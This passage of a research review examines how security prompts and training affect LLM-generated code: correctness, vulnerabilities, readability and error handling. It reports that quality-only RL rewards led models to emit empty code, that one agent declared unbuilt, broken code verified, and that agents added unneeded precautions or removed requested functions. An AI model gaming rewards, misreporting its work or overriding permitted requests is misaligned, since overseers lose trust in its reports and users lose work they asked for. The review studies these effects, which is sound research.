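The linter Flake8 found slightly more style violations per 100 logical lines with the security message for all seven models, but the increase was significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose less than 2%, from 44.50 to 45.18. Multiplying these rates by the average program length for each message gives about 9.1 violations per program with the standard message and 12.7 with the security message, an increase of 39%. Nearly all of that increase came from longer programs, so a raw count would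 exaggerate the change in style.

Even the violation rate is a poor guide to readability. With the standard message, 98.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's violations were stray spaces, nearly all on blank lines. Excluding stray spaces, its rate was 0.57 with the standard message and 0.62 with the security message. If asking for secure code made the model more careful in general, its code should have become tidier, but it stayed about as tidy as before.

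### Why the analyzer results don't settle the question

The additional code might be justified if it made the programs much more secure. Siddeeq and colleagues ran two static analyzers, Bandit and Semgrep, but these found too little to show whether it did. Semgrep produced one finding across all 2,590 programs and 185 reference solutions. On the 120 shared tasks, Bandit flagged 8 to 21 items for each combination of model and message, compared with 12 in the reference solutions. The security message left the Bandit total unchanged for three models and changed it by at most ten for the other four.

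Over all 185 tasks, GPT-4o's Bandit total fell from 24 to 15, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's low-severity findings rose from 0 to 20. Such an increase doesn't necessarily mean the code is less safe. Added error handling can trigger alerts, because one of Bandit's low-severity rules flags handlers that silently ignore errors.

A low count isn't evidence of security either, because analyzers often fail to detect missing checks. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), a pilot study of 12 web applications, reports 51 confirmed weaknesses in the six built from ordinary prompts and 24 in the six whose prompts included security requirements. Only manual testing detected the most severe one. CodeAssay has no attack tests, so it can't show whether its programs became more secure.

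More branches don't necessarily make code safer. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), a model revised programs repeatedly, and the programs whose complexity increased more also tended to gain more vulnerabilities (r = 0.64). Many of the revisions were meant to improve something other than security, such as speed, so the correlation doesn't show that added input checks cause vulnerabilities.

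### Other security prompts

The security message in CodeAssay follows *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2025). Their most effective single prompt told the model that it was a very security-aware developer who avoids weaknesses, without naming any particular check. They tested it on 202 Python tasks that tend to lead models to write vulnerable code. The share of programs in which both Semgrep and CodeQL found the expected weakness fell from 7.43% to 3.27% for GPT-4o and from 7.65% to 4.06% for GPT-4o-mini. It rose slightly for the older GPT-3.5.

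The same sentence barely affected correctness. GPT-4o-mini's pass@1 on HumanEval was 86.77% without it and 86.65% with it. When Bruni and colleagues instead had the model criticise and rewrite its code, pass@1 fell to about 77%, a loss similar to the one Patir and colleagues found with self-criticism. In informal use, Bruni and colleagues also found the rewritten answers overcautious and too wordy. They didn't measure program length in the main experiment, so it's unclear whether the persona alone would have lengthened the code as CodeAssay's list of practices did.

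The wording of a security prompt affects how well it works. Kadam describes SecureForge, which repeatedly revises a system prompt in response to Semgrep's findings. The revised prompt reduced weaknesses in working programs by up to 48% compared with an ordinary security prompt, without a clear change in correctness.

Security prompts can do much more harm when a model rewrites code that already works. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) selected 17 issues in real Python projects that three models had all solved. It then had each model rewrite its solutions with four prompts, one each for better security, maintainability, speed and memory use. The security and maintainability prompts included the relevant CodeQL findings. With the security prompt, only 2 of GPT-4o's 17 rewritten solutions still worked, compared with 8 to 10 for each of the other prompts. CodeQL had found no security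 problem in 15 of GPT-4o's original solutions, so there was little to improve.

Most of the other two models' solutions still worked with the security prompt (12 of 17 for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 14 for Claude Sonnet 4). Maintainability alerts rose in 4 of DeepSeek-Reasoner's 12 working solutions and fell in none. The sample is tiny, and many of the rewritten solutions failed because the model described its changes in a format that the software couldn't apply. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the code itself, but it is a reason not to ask for security improvements when no one has found a flaw.

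Prompts that ask for qualities other than security can also reduce correctness. In Lin, Kim and colleagues' *RobuNFR* (2025), requests for better error handling, readability, design or speed lowered pass@1 by up to 39% on older models.

### Care or boilerplate?

The figures suggest that much of the added code in CodeAssay consists of checks. A simple check, such as raising an error if an argument isn't a whole number, adds two logical lines and one path. GPT-4o-mini added an average of 3.6 lines and 1.67 paths per program. That is about 2.2 lines per path, compared with 3.3 in its ordinary code. Claude Sonnet 5 added far more lines relative to its increase in mean complexity, so it probably wrote other code besides short checks, such as separate helper functions.

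Some of these checks are useful and others are boilerplate, code added by routine whether or not it's needed. If a function would otherwise accept a negative price and return a wrong total, a check prevents a bug. If it would fail on a non-numeric price anyway, a type check mainly changes the error message. Both kinds of check have the same effect on length and complexity, so these measures can't distinguish useful checks from boilerplate.

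The hidden tests provide some evidence that the checks rarely prevented ordinary bugs. GPT-4o-mini failed 42 tasks with the standard message, so it had plenty of room to improve, but it failed 46 with the security message. The best models had almost no room to improve. The tests could also miss the benefit of checks that the task doesn't specify but that would help in real use.

Some of the extra code was probably in programs with little or no attack surface. The four categories most likely to involve untrusted input (files, web, databases and cryptography) contain 64 of the 185 tasks, so at least 56 of the 120 shared tasks come from other categories. If Claude Sonnet 5 had lengthened only the programs in those four categories, it would have added more than 33 lines to each on average, while the reference solutions average only about 20 lines.

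The models could have added checks to a sorting function because they were being more careful in general, or simply because the system prompt told them to validate *all* inputs. Testing a prompt that keeps the security-conscious persona but drops the list of practices would help separate these explanations. It would also help to test a control prompt of similar length about something other than security.

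An experiment on complete applications gives clearer examples of boilerplate. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each build 100 web applications with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph reduced analyzer findings per application by about a third and increased the number of external packages each application declared from about 3 to more than 6.

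Many of those packages had nothing to do with the application. Twenty of the specifications for JavaScript applications described programs with no users, accounts or sessions. The agents still declared a login or session package in 95% of the comparable applications when the prompt included the security paragraph, and in 45% when it didn't. The paragraph required password hashing and secure session cookies for every task, even a page that only greets a visitor by name. The agents seem to have treated these requirements as features to build rather than as conditions that apply only where relevant.

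High-severity alerts about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but those about vulnerable packages rose from 198 to 344, roughly in line with the growth in the number of packages. Andročec acknowledges that the security paragraph also made the prompt longer and led the agents to build more, so the experiment can't show that the security wording alone caused the changes.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents, like a careful programmer, leave out a safeguard after learning that the failure it guards against can't happen. The agents weren't given a security prompt. The study used 200 pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact. In one group of pairs, that fact was whether the project contained evidence ruling out a particular failure, such as a guarantee that two processes never write to a file at once. Across eight models, agents took unnecessary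 precautions in 30.2% of runs with the evidence and 39.2% without it. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models in CodeAssay, took them equally often in both cases.

Some of this defensive work therefore looks like habit rather than a response to risk, and tests rarely catch it. Across all task types in Luo and colleagues' experiment, 92.7% of runs with unnecessary precautions still passed the functional tests. But the 20 developers who reviewed successful runs would have accepted without changes only 38% of those with unnecessary precautions, compared with 78% of the others.

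## One-sentence security reminders on larger programming tasks

CodeAssay's short tasks couldn't show whether the security message made the code safer. Benchmarks built from real projects can test this better because they include attacks on the finished program. They also test coding agents, which read an existing project, edit its files and run commands, so any security measure has to work with code that the agent didn't write.

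### One sentence added to 450 tasks

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu and colleagues turned each of their 150 vulnerabilities into three tasks of different sizes. In the smallest, the agent fills in one or more missing functions, about 155 lines on average. In the middle one, it writes whole files, and in the largest, it rebuilds a source tree of about 4,100 lines. The agent can build and run the project but never sees the functional and security tests.

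For the reminder test, four models repeated all 450 tasks with one sentence added to each task statement. The added sentence was a request for code that meets the functional requirements "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". Each cell gives the result without the sentence, then with it.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | Joint score (%) | Secure share of working programs (%) |
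|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 → 87.6 | 24.7 → 46.2 | 27.7 → 52.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 → 91.8 | 22.0 → 37.6 | 24.6 → 41.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 → 87.6 | 21.3 → 38.2 | 24.5 → 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 → 70.4 | 18.0 → 19.1 | 24.5 → 27.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working and secure code for 208 tasks instead of 111. This gain is far too large to be chance, as are those for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. The changes in pass@1 could be chance, because each model tried each task only once, and the difference between two identical runs could have a standard deviation of about 2 points for the three stronger models and 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

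The reminder didn't noticeably reduce ordinary bugs either. Together, the three models that became more secure solved 1,195 of 1,350 tasks without it and 1,201 with it. The reminder also mentioned the functional requirements, so it explicitly covered correctness as well as security. If it had made the models more careful in general, more of the 155 original failures should have disappeared.

Correctness probably held up partly because many of the repairs are small. For example, one task is to rebuild a Java service that runs the system's `mount` command with values from a database. Without a reminder, four of the six models in the main experiment wrote code that passes the values to the operating system as a list of separate arguments. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 wrote code that joins the values into one string for a command shell, which lets an attacker add commands. All six versions passed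 the same functional tests.

Human experts rewrote any specification in the benchmark that required the vulnerable behaviour, so an agent never has to choose between completing the task and writing secure code, unlike in some of the BigCodeBench tasks that Dai and colleagues used.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result is harder to explain, because without the reminder its working programs were secure as often as those of Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. When Wu and colleagues' experts read 20 of its failed attempts, they found calls to the wrong versions of libraries and validation "in name only". A model with these habits might respond to a reminder by adding checks that don't work. But this is a guess, since the attempts the experts read came from the main experiment, which had no reminder.

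### Which weaknesses the reminder fixed

The gains differed greatly by type of weakness. The table gives the average joint score of the three models that improved. Wu and colleagues give only approximate results for prompts with the reminder.

| Weakness type | What goes wrong | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program uses memory outside the intended area or after releasing it | 35% | About 50% |
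| Path and file handling | A user's file name or upload gets past the intended limits | 25% | About 50% |
| Deserialization | The program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker has prepared | 19% | About 50% |
| Server-side request forgery | An attacker makes the server fetch an address of the attacker's choice | 3% | Near the bottom |
| Information exposure | The program reveals data that the recipient shouldn't see | 0% | Near the bottom |

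The last three rows are each based on only seven or eight vulnerabilities. The other 80 vulnerabilities in the benchmark involve injection, access control or input validation. Given the overall scores, the models' average on these must have risen from a little over 20% to about 40%, so the reminder helped with most kinds of weakness.

Many of the weaknesses that became less common have a standard fix within the code being written, such as checking an index or resolving a path. For deserialization, the fix can be a single added argument. One task is to write an importer that reads uploaded settings in YAML. The default parser of the Java library SnakeYAML can create any object named in the file, including one that writes to the server's disk. Passing the parser a `SafeConstructor` prevents this.

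Preventing information exposure and request forgery requires a decision that the specification leaves open, such as which addresses the server may contact. LocalAI, a program for running AI models, lets users supply the address of a model catalogue. If the address begins with "file://", the server reads a file from its own disk. The published repair resolves the path and checks that it lies inside the models directory, much like the check in version B of the constructed report-loading example. None of the six models added this check in the main experiment.

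Models can write this check, since they use it in ordinary path traversal tasks, but they seem not to recognise that it also applies when the path is part of a web address. This fits pattern avoidance better than broad carefulness, because a careful programmer would consider what a stranger could do with the address, whatever its form.

However, low scores on these two types do not always indicate carelessness. Wu and colleagues ran the agents without a human to consult, so the agents could not ask which addresses to allow, as a human developer could. A wrong guess could break a legitimate use. The LocalAI task is a clearer failure because the project already had a models directory, which suggests a sensible limit.

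As with SecPI, the results contradict the narrowest form of pattern avoidance. The reminder named no weakness, yet it led the models to make quite different repairs to how their code handled memory, files and uploaded data. It seems to make models use a broad range of security knowledge they already have, but only where the task resembles a familiar problem.

A model can handle ordinary errors carefully and still write insecure code. Without any reminder, Kimi-K3 wrote its own tests for the YAML importer and found that a corrupt archive would be reported as a successful but empty import. It fixed this, and its code passed 33 checks of its own and then all 14 hidden functional tests. But it used the default parser, and all four attacks succeeded. None of its own tests had tried a malicious file. Wu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it can't show how often models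 handle ordinary errors well but miss security flaws.

### Telling the agent which weakness to avoid

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether more specific guidance works better than a general one-sentence reminder. They used SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests from 100 Python projects. For each request, they took the version of the project before a commit that fixed a vulnerability, removed the affected feature and asked an agent to write it again. The reference solutions average 175 lines, in projects that average 236,000 lines.

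The standard prompt in SusVibes already reminds the agent to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, so the low scores come from agents that were given a security reminder. The best agent on correctness, Claude Sonnet 4 with the SWE-agent software, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but working and secure code for only 11.8%.

Zhao and colleagues added two kinds of guidance to this reminder. In one condition, the agent read a list of all the weakness types in the benchmark, chose those relevant to the task and wrote the code with them in mind. In the other, they told the agent the task's actual weakness in the prompt.

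| Prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 | pass@1 | Joint score | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| General reminder and weaknesses chosen by the agent | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29.0% |
| General reminder and the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27.3% |

The joint score rose by only five or six tasks, which could be chance. When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, it solved 13 fewer tasks, which is less likely to be chance, though it still could be. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent defended better against attacks but sometimes neglected functional requirements or edge cases.

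Irrelevant guidance may have contributed to that loss. The agent chose an average of 7.2 weakness types per task, although the average task involves only 1.1. It also had to read the long list and save its choices in a separate file. Naming the actual weakness required none of this work and reduced the number of working solutions by only three.

Even when the prompt named the actual weakness, 75 of the 103 working solutions were vulnerable. The agent still had to find where in the project the weakness mattered. For example, one task in the web framework Django is to write a function that checks passwords. With the general reminder, Claude Sonnet 4's version returned immediately if an account had no usable password. The code gave the right answer, but an attacker could measure the difference in response time to learn which user names exist. The secure version does some otherwise unnecessary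 work so that every check takes about the same time.

Another vulnerable solution looks more like an ordinary mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write code that restores a user's login session. Its code read the session's creation time and maximum age but never compared them, so an old session would remain valid indefinitely. This prompt also included the reminder. A generally more careful model should not have left the expiry limit unused.

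Security tests taken from real fixes can underestimate security, because they may pass only the original developer's solution. Five experts reviewed the SusVibes tests and found that only about half would pass every secure alternative. They rewrote the other tests or removed their tasks. Wu and colleagues still point to a published Django test that checks whether the code calls a particular helper function. Such tests could lower the scores somewhat, but the agent's failures to limit session lifetimes or clean redirect addresses were real.

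Newer agents do better on SusVibes tasks, mainly on correctness. The security company Endor Labs runs a public ranking that extends the benchmark and detects agents that look up the fix in the project's history, according to its *Is AI Coding Safe?*. In April 2026, its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* ranked GPT-5.5 first, with scores of 84.9% for correctness and 24.0% for security in the coding tool Cursor. The same model scored 62.6% and 22.4% in OpenAI's Codex, so changing the tool changed correctness by 22 points but security by less than two.

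### A different mix of weaknesses

A security prompt can also change which weaknesses a model produces without much reducing the number of vulnerable programs. In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) tested several system prompts on 424 short Python tasks, using GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. The basic structured prompt asked for readable code with explicit error handling. Three others added security guidance, and the strongest warned that the code might face malicious users. The researchers scanned the programs with Bandit and CodeQL, and manually reviewed the solutions to 15 tasks.

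Each cell compares the basic structured prompt with the strongest security prompt. The middle four rows show shares of all findings rather than of programs, and the severity ratings come from Bandit alone.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with at least one finding | 76.3% → 72.0% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| High-severity findings | 20.8% → 13.6% | 21.2% → 24.4% |
| Code injection (running text as code) | 10.1% → 4.1% | 9.3% → 10.2% |
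| OS command injection | 43.9% → 49.7% | 43.3% → 38.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 23.7% → 21.0% | 26.1% → 21.4% |
| Tasks where the model removed or replaced a requested dangerous construct | 3 of 15 → 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 → 4 of 15 |

With the security guidance, GPT-4o used fewer functions such as `eval`. Command injection, the most common weakness, remained common. Its share of the findings rose, but part of that rise may reflect the fall in other types. The proportion of programs with any finding fell by only 4.3 percentage points.

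Llama's larger drop in weaknesses is hard to interpret because the model failed to produce valid code for 150 tasks with the strongest security prompt, compared with 51 with the basic one. If it refused the riskiest tasks, the remaining programs would contain fewer weaknesses even if the prompt had not made any of them safer.

The last row of the table is closer to pattern avoidance. Some tasks explicitly asked for a dangerous function, and the models often replaced it with a safer one, such as a more limited expression evaluator instead of `eval`. Such a replacement can be sensible, but it may reject input that the user needs. Urmi and colleagues didn't run functional tests, so they couldn't tell how often this happened. All the solutions they read did address the task, so the models weren't avoiding security findings by writing empty or unrelated programs.

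These results are weak evidence about current agents, because both models are old and many of the tasks make insecure code likely. But they show that counting only severe alerts can mislead. GPT-4o improved by a third on that measure, although almost as many of its programs had a detectable weakness as before.

### Why correctness falls in some settings and holds in others

The largest losses tend to occur where security guidance conflicts with the task. If a model removes a function that the user requested, the program can fail however capable the model is. Wu and colleagues excluded such conflicts from their specifications. Every task in SusVibes has a secure solution, since the original developers' repairs pass all the tests. A direct conflict therefore can't explain the loss there.

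Specific guidance helps only if it is relevant. In SusVibes, naming one correct weakness hardly changed correctness, whereas a broad search for weaknesses may have lowered it by 7 points. CodeAssay found that longer lists of security practices also lead to more code. Each added check could reject valid input. A short reminder lets the model do nothing where there is no risk, but it can still do harm. In SecPI's tests, o3 scored lower on contest problems when given one.

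Model strength clearly affects how much security a reminder adds, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost nothing from the sentence that helped three stronger models. Its effect on correctness is less certain, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 3.2-point loss could be chance. Comparing Wu and colleagues' stable results with the losses in SusVibes doesn't settle this, because the two experiments used different prompts and tasks, and models from different years.

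Larger tasks leave more room for mistakes, with or without a reminder. In SusVibes, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 66.9% of tasks that required changes to one file, but only 30.3% of those that required changes to more than two. Security doesn't necessarily fall as well. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass@1 was 94.0% on the smallest tasks and 84.7% on the largest, while its joint score rose from 20.0% to 30.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the original vulnerable design, whereas one building a whole module can choose a safer one. The effect of a reminder might therefore depend on task size, but the published scores with a reminder combine all three task sizes.

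Running the code before submitting it lets an agent catch some of the damage. RealSec-bench found that general security guidelines often produced code that didn't compile, which an agent can discover by building it. But agents don't always get their code to build before submitting it. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's build failed because it had no network access. The model dismissed the failure as a restriction of the test environment, reread its file and declared the work verified, although the file called a method that doesn't exist. Kimi-K3 and Claude Fable 5 had the same network problem but found the necessary libraries on the machine and compiled their code.

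Code can build successfully even if a security check is too strict, and tests written by the agent may repeat its misunderstanding. The SusVibes agents could also run their code, but correctness fell when they searched for weaknesses first. Giving the same agents each prompt with and without permission to run code would show how much testing protects against this loss of correctness.

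## Readability, maintainability and error handling after security hardening

A program can pass its functional tests and resist every attack but still be hard to read, change or debug. Security training and prompts rarely mention readability, maintainability or ease of debugging, so these qualities are a good test of whether a model is careful in general, but few researchers have measured them.

### How often researchers look for side effects

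Kadam calls the evidence on whether security hardening harms readability "almost absent". In Kadam's count, 15 of 124 training studies and 15 of 113 prompting studies measured a quality they weren't trying to improve. Even these studies may not be about security, because more of the 628 reviewed studies target efficiency (335) than security (182). Functional correctness was measured more often, in 114 of the training studies and 79 of the prompting studies.

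Kadam, who works at the company Cerby, wrote the review alone. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies and extracted the data, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. A colleague who recoded a sample agreed with 85.6% of the extracted fields. Kadam couldn't obtain the full text of 687 of the 1,777 reports sought. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but 12% is low enough that the practice would still be uncommon unless the review contained a great many errors.

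### Sixty-six methods on one model

Kadam compared 66 methods directly by running them all on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. The 66 include the most-cited methods and recent ones whose developers report large gains, and 29 of the 66 target security.

The experiment has two reference points. The first, the single-shot baseline, is one program written from the plain prompt. The second is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes about four programs per task. Software discards those that fail the example tests in the prompt and keeps the one with the fewest analyzer findings, weighted by importance.

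Compared with best-of-*n*, 23 of the 29 security methods produced code that triggered fewer warnings from CyberSecEval's rule-based detector. Only 6 of the 29 had a higher joint score on CWEval, and none of those six differences exceeded the margin of error. The detector looks for known insecure patterns, so a method can reduce warnings by removing those patterns. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) explains that a program fails CWEval's security test only if it behaves insecurely under attack.

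Best-of-*n* is a demanding comparison because choosing among four programs raises the joint score from 47.9% to 57.1%. The single-shot baseline is more useful for studying side effects, since it shows what the model does without help. The fourteen methods that are clearly aimed at security and change only the prompt, the feedback or the retrieved text all had fewer warnings than this baseline and higher joint scores, by 1.7 to 10.1 percentage points.

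The published head-to-head table reports readability as a Pylint score. Pylint is a linter for Python, and its default score falls with the number of problems per statement:

```
score = 10 − 10 · (5 · errors + warnings + refactoring messages + style messages) / statements
```

A difference of 0.3 therefore corresponds to three minor messages per 100 statements. The table below shows the two reference points and seven of the fourteen methods, including those with the lowest and highest Pylint scores. EvalPlus combines the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

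| Method | How it works | Pylint score | CWEval joint score | Flagged by CyberSecEval | EvalPlus pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single shot | Plain prompt | 6.83 | 47.9% | 32.6% | 93.8% |
| Best-of-*n* | Chooses among about four programs | 7.69 | 57.1% | 26.6% | 90.0% |
| Constitutional Spec-Driven Development | Puts security rules in the specification | 6.49 | 57.1% | 23.5% | 93.9% |
| SecureForge | Uses a system prompt revised for security | 6.54 | 52.9% | 28.7% | 87.9% |
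| RefleXGen | Revises code using a memory of past repairs | 6.56 | 57.6% | 25.3% | 93.2% |
| CodeGuarder | Retrieves security knowledge | 6.81 | 53.1% | 21.7% | 89.6% |
| PromSec | Rewrites the prompt until warnings stop | 7.15 | 57.8% | 23.3% | 85.7% |
| Mitigation-Aware Chain-of-Thought | Reasons about mitigations, with retrieval | 7.32 | 49.5% | 24.2% | 85.9% |
| Just-in-time remediation | Finds and repairs vulnerabilities in several steps | 7.45 | 56.1% | 22.9% | 92.6% |

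Seven of the fourteen methods scored higher on Pylint than the single-shot baseline, and seven scored lower. All fourteen averaged 6.89, compared with 6.83 for the baseline. Only the last two methods in the table differed from the baseline by clearly more than the margin of error of roughly 0.3 points. Just-in-time remediation averages 9.4 model calls per task, so repeated rewriting may explain some of its gain.

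Kadam computed these scores on ordinary programming exercises, which contain almost nothing for an attacker to exploit. If hardening made a model more careful in general, its code should be tidier on these exercises too. Security scores rose consistently but the average tidiness score didn't change, which fits pattern avoidance better than general care. The unchanged average also gives no sign that hardening makes code much less tidy. But the score is only a rough proxy for readability, and it covers every program, whether or not it works. A method that deletes code, as PromSec did on older models, could therefore improve its score even if the programs stopped working.

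Thirteen of the fourteen security methods scored lower than the single-shot baseline for correctness on EvalPlus, but eleven scored higher on LiveCodeBench problems published after Gemma's training data ended. Across all 66 methods, including those unrelated to security, 58 scored lower on EvalPlus and 44 scored higher on LiveCodeBench, so security is probably not the cause. Kadam suggests that the model may have seen the EvalPlus exercises in training, or that a score near 94% has more room to fall than to rise.

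Constitutional Spec-Driven Development is the most interesting exception. With a single call per task, it raised the joint score by 9.2 points and the LiveCodeBench score from 69.9% to 76.8%. Both gains exceeded the margin of error. If security prompts make models more careful in general, we would expect them to reduce ordinary bugs like this. However, the Pylint score fell slightly, and the gain on newer contest problems was within the margin of error. With so many comparisons, a few gains of this size could also occur by chance.

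### Better models are both tidier and safer

Models that write more secure code also tend to write more readable code. Kadam tested thirteen current models without any special method. Those that solved more problems from recent programming contests also had higher joint scores on CWEval (r = 0.95) and fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines (r = −0.96), but their code was not noticeably faster.

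These correlations are a reason to choose a better model, but they don't show that making a given model more secure will also make its code easier to maintain. A stronger model differs from a weaker one in size, data and training, any of which could improve both security and tidiness. Hardening changes one model in one respect, and in the fourteen cases above, security and tidiness didn't move together.

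### Repairing code until the analyzers are satisfied

Kadam's main experiment measures readability in more ways, but tests no method that targets security alone. The closest is a loop that checks the model's program with Pylint, Bandit (a security analyzer) and Safety (which checks packages for known vulnerabilities). Each round, the loop sends the model up to three findings, with security findings first. It keeps a revision only if the example tests pass and the number of findings falls. Because Pylint's findings include style problems, the loop targets style as well as security.

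A language-model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated readability and maintainability from 1 to 5, with a correction for length. Each cell lists the results for a single shot, the analyzer loop and best-of-four sampling, in that order.

| Model | Security issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.40 / 1.20 / 2.78 | 4.30 / 4.53 / 4.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.14 / 1.84 / 3.73 | 3.55 / 3.75 / 3.92 |
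| Gemma 4 31B | 4.53 / 1.78 / 3.56 | 3.74 / 3.94 / 4.48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.98 / 1.85 / 3.63 | 3.96 / 3.84 / 4.27 |

By the analyzers' count, the loop removed over 60% of the security issues on every model and a similar share of the maintainability issues. But on all four models, the judge rated its code lower than code from best-of-four sampling, which had the same budget of model calls. The judge rated the loop's code higher than single-shot code on three models and lower on one, so the loop didn't generally make code less readable.

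The judge's ratings are more credible here than in the earlier studies where such ratings barely matched human ones. Kadam's hand ratings of 440 programs correlated with the judge's at 0.79. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also rated the loop's code below best-of-four code on three of the four models. The human raters found a smaller difference of 0.14 points on the same scale, which is within the margin of error. They were Kadam and a colleague, though neither could see which method had produced a program.

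Security test scores improved less than warning counts did. The loop raised the CWEval joint score by 5 to 8 points over a single shot, which is within the margin of error for each model individually. Maintainers may also reject code that passes an analyzer. Kadam cites a user study in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that CodeQL had passed.

### Asking for quality in a single call

Asking for good code is even simpler, but it made the analyzers' results worse. Kadam added an instruction that named the quality to improve and had each model write one program per task. Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines rose on all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer, so issues per program rose too. Changes in cognitive complexity, which gives extra weight to nested branches and loops, were within the margin of error. The first judge rated the code from two models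 slightly higher, but the second judge's ratings didn't confirm the improvement.

This instruction's effect resembles that of the security message in CodeAssay, which made code longer and more complex without making it tidier, though this instruction isn't a security prompt either. If a model doesn't reliably write maintainable code when asked directly, there is little reason to expect it to do so in response to a security request that never mentions maintainability. However, the extra instruction may have had little to add, because the readability tasks already stated a requirement, such as a naming style or a maximum length.

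The instruction's effect on security was inconsistent across the four models. The CWEval joint score fell by 8.8 points on Claude Opus 5.5 and rose by 11.4 points on Gemma 4 31B. It fell by about a point on the other two models, which could be chance.

### Training against warnings

Kadam also trained the two Gemma models with reinforcement learning, giving a reward when a program passed its tests and had no analyzer findings. The table compares the original and trained models, both with best-of-four sampling.

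| Measure | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 19.2 → 12.9 | 20.7 → 14.0 |
| Security issues per 1,000 lines | 3.56 → 2.82 | 3.63 → 3.16 |
| Mean cognitive complexity per function | 8.86 → 8.39 | 9.91 → 9.37 |
| Judge's rating | 4.48 → 4.51 | 4.27 → 4.44 |
| CWEval joint score | 55.4% → 56.2% | 50.4% → 53.2% |

The trained models wrote code with about a third fewer maintainability issues, but most other measures barely changed. The judge's rating rose by more than the margin of error only for the smaller model, and the human raters saw no clear difference. Training against analyzer findings seems to have taught the models mainly to avoid those findings. It did not make the code less readable. Because the training also rewarded tidiness, even a large improvement would not have been a side effect of security training.

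### Why a quality reward produced empty code

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) introduced REAL, a reinforcement-learning method that combines program analysis with functional tests. Kadam describes it as the clearest attempt to train for security, maintainability and correctness together. The tests are an essential part of the reward, because REAL's developers first found that rewarding quality alone led the model to write empty programs or only comments.

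An analyzer can only deduct points for code that exists. Suppose a program earns 1 if the analyzer finds nothing and 0 otherwise. If 60% of the model's ordinary programs are clean, they earn 0.6 on average, while an empty file always earns 1. Once the model happens to produce an empty or nearly empty answer, training on this score makes such answers more likely. Kadam cites another case in which effectively empty output got the highest possible Maintainability Index.

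Adding a reward for correctness helps, but the way the two are combined matters. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a weighted sum:

```
R = α · R_func + β · R_sec
```

R_func is the reward for functionality, and R_sec is based on Bandit's findings. In a simplified case where both weights are 0.5 and each part is either 0 or 1, a working program with no findings earns 1. A working program with a finding earns 0.5, but so does an empty program, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the working program to the empty one. SecureCodeRL reduces this problem by giving partial credit for progress towards passing the tests. Another solution is to count security only if the program passes the tests, so that an empty file earns 0.

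A weaker safeguard is to check that there is valid code to analyse. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a check for empty output and applies its Pylint reward only to programs that parse. A file containing only a comment would pass both checks, because it isn't empty and Python can parse it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing code rewards on execution whenever tests exist, and making rewards for secondary goals depend on correct execution where possible.

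Code that passes its tests can still be useless to anyone who has to extend it, because a model can write special cases for the inputs it expects. REAL's results also provide little evidence about readability in the ordinary sense. Its maintainability detector is MyPy, which checks whether a program's types are consistent, and REAL used the same detectors for the reward and the evaluation.

### Error handling

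Readability measures mostly don't cover error handling, where security and maintenance can conflict. In Python, a program signals an error by raising an exception, and an `except` block contains the code that handles it. The following invented example uses a separate service to check whether a user may read a report. The versions differ in what happens when that service is down.

```python
# Version 1: grants access after any error
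def may_read(user, report):
    try:
        return policy.allows(user, report)
    except Exception:
        return True

# Version 2: refuses access but hides the error
def may_read(user, report):
    try:
        return policy.allows(user, report)
    except Exception:
        return False

# Version 3: refuses access and records the error
def may_read(user, report):
    try:
        return policy.allows(user, report)
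    except PolicyUnavailable:
        log.exception("policy check failed for report %s", report.id)
        return False
```

Version 1 fails open, so an attacker who can overload the service can read every report. Version 2 fails safely, but its catch-all handler also catches programming mistakes. If someone misspells `allows`, the program locks out every user without recording why. Version 3 handles only the expected failure and writes the details to a log. Any other exception stops the request, so the user still gets no access and the mistake becomes visible.

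All three versions pass functional tests while the service is running. Version 1 fails an attack test that shuts the service down, but that test can't distinguish version 2 from version 3, just as security tests couldn't distinguish versions B and C of the report loader.

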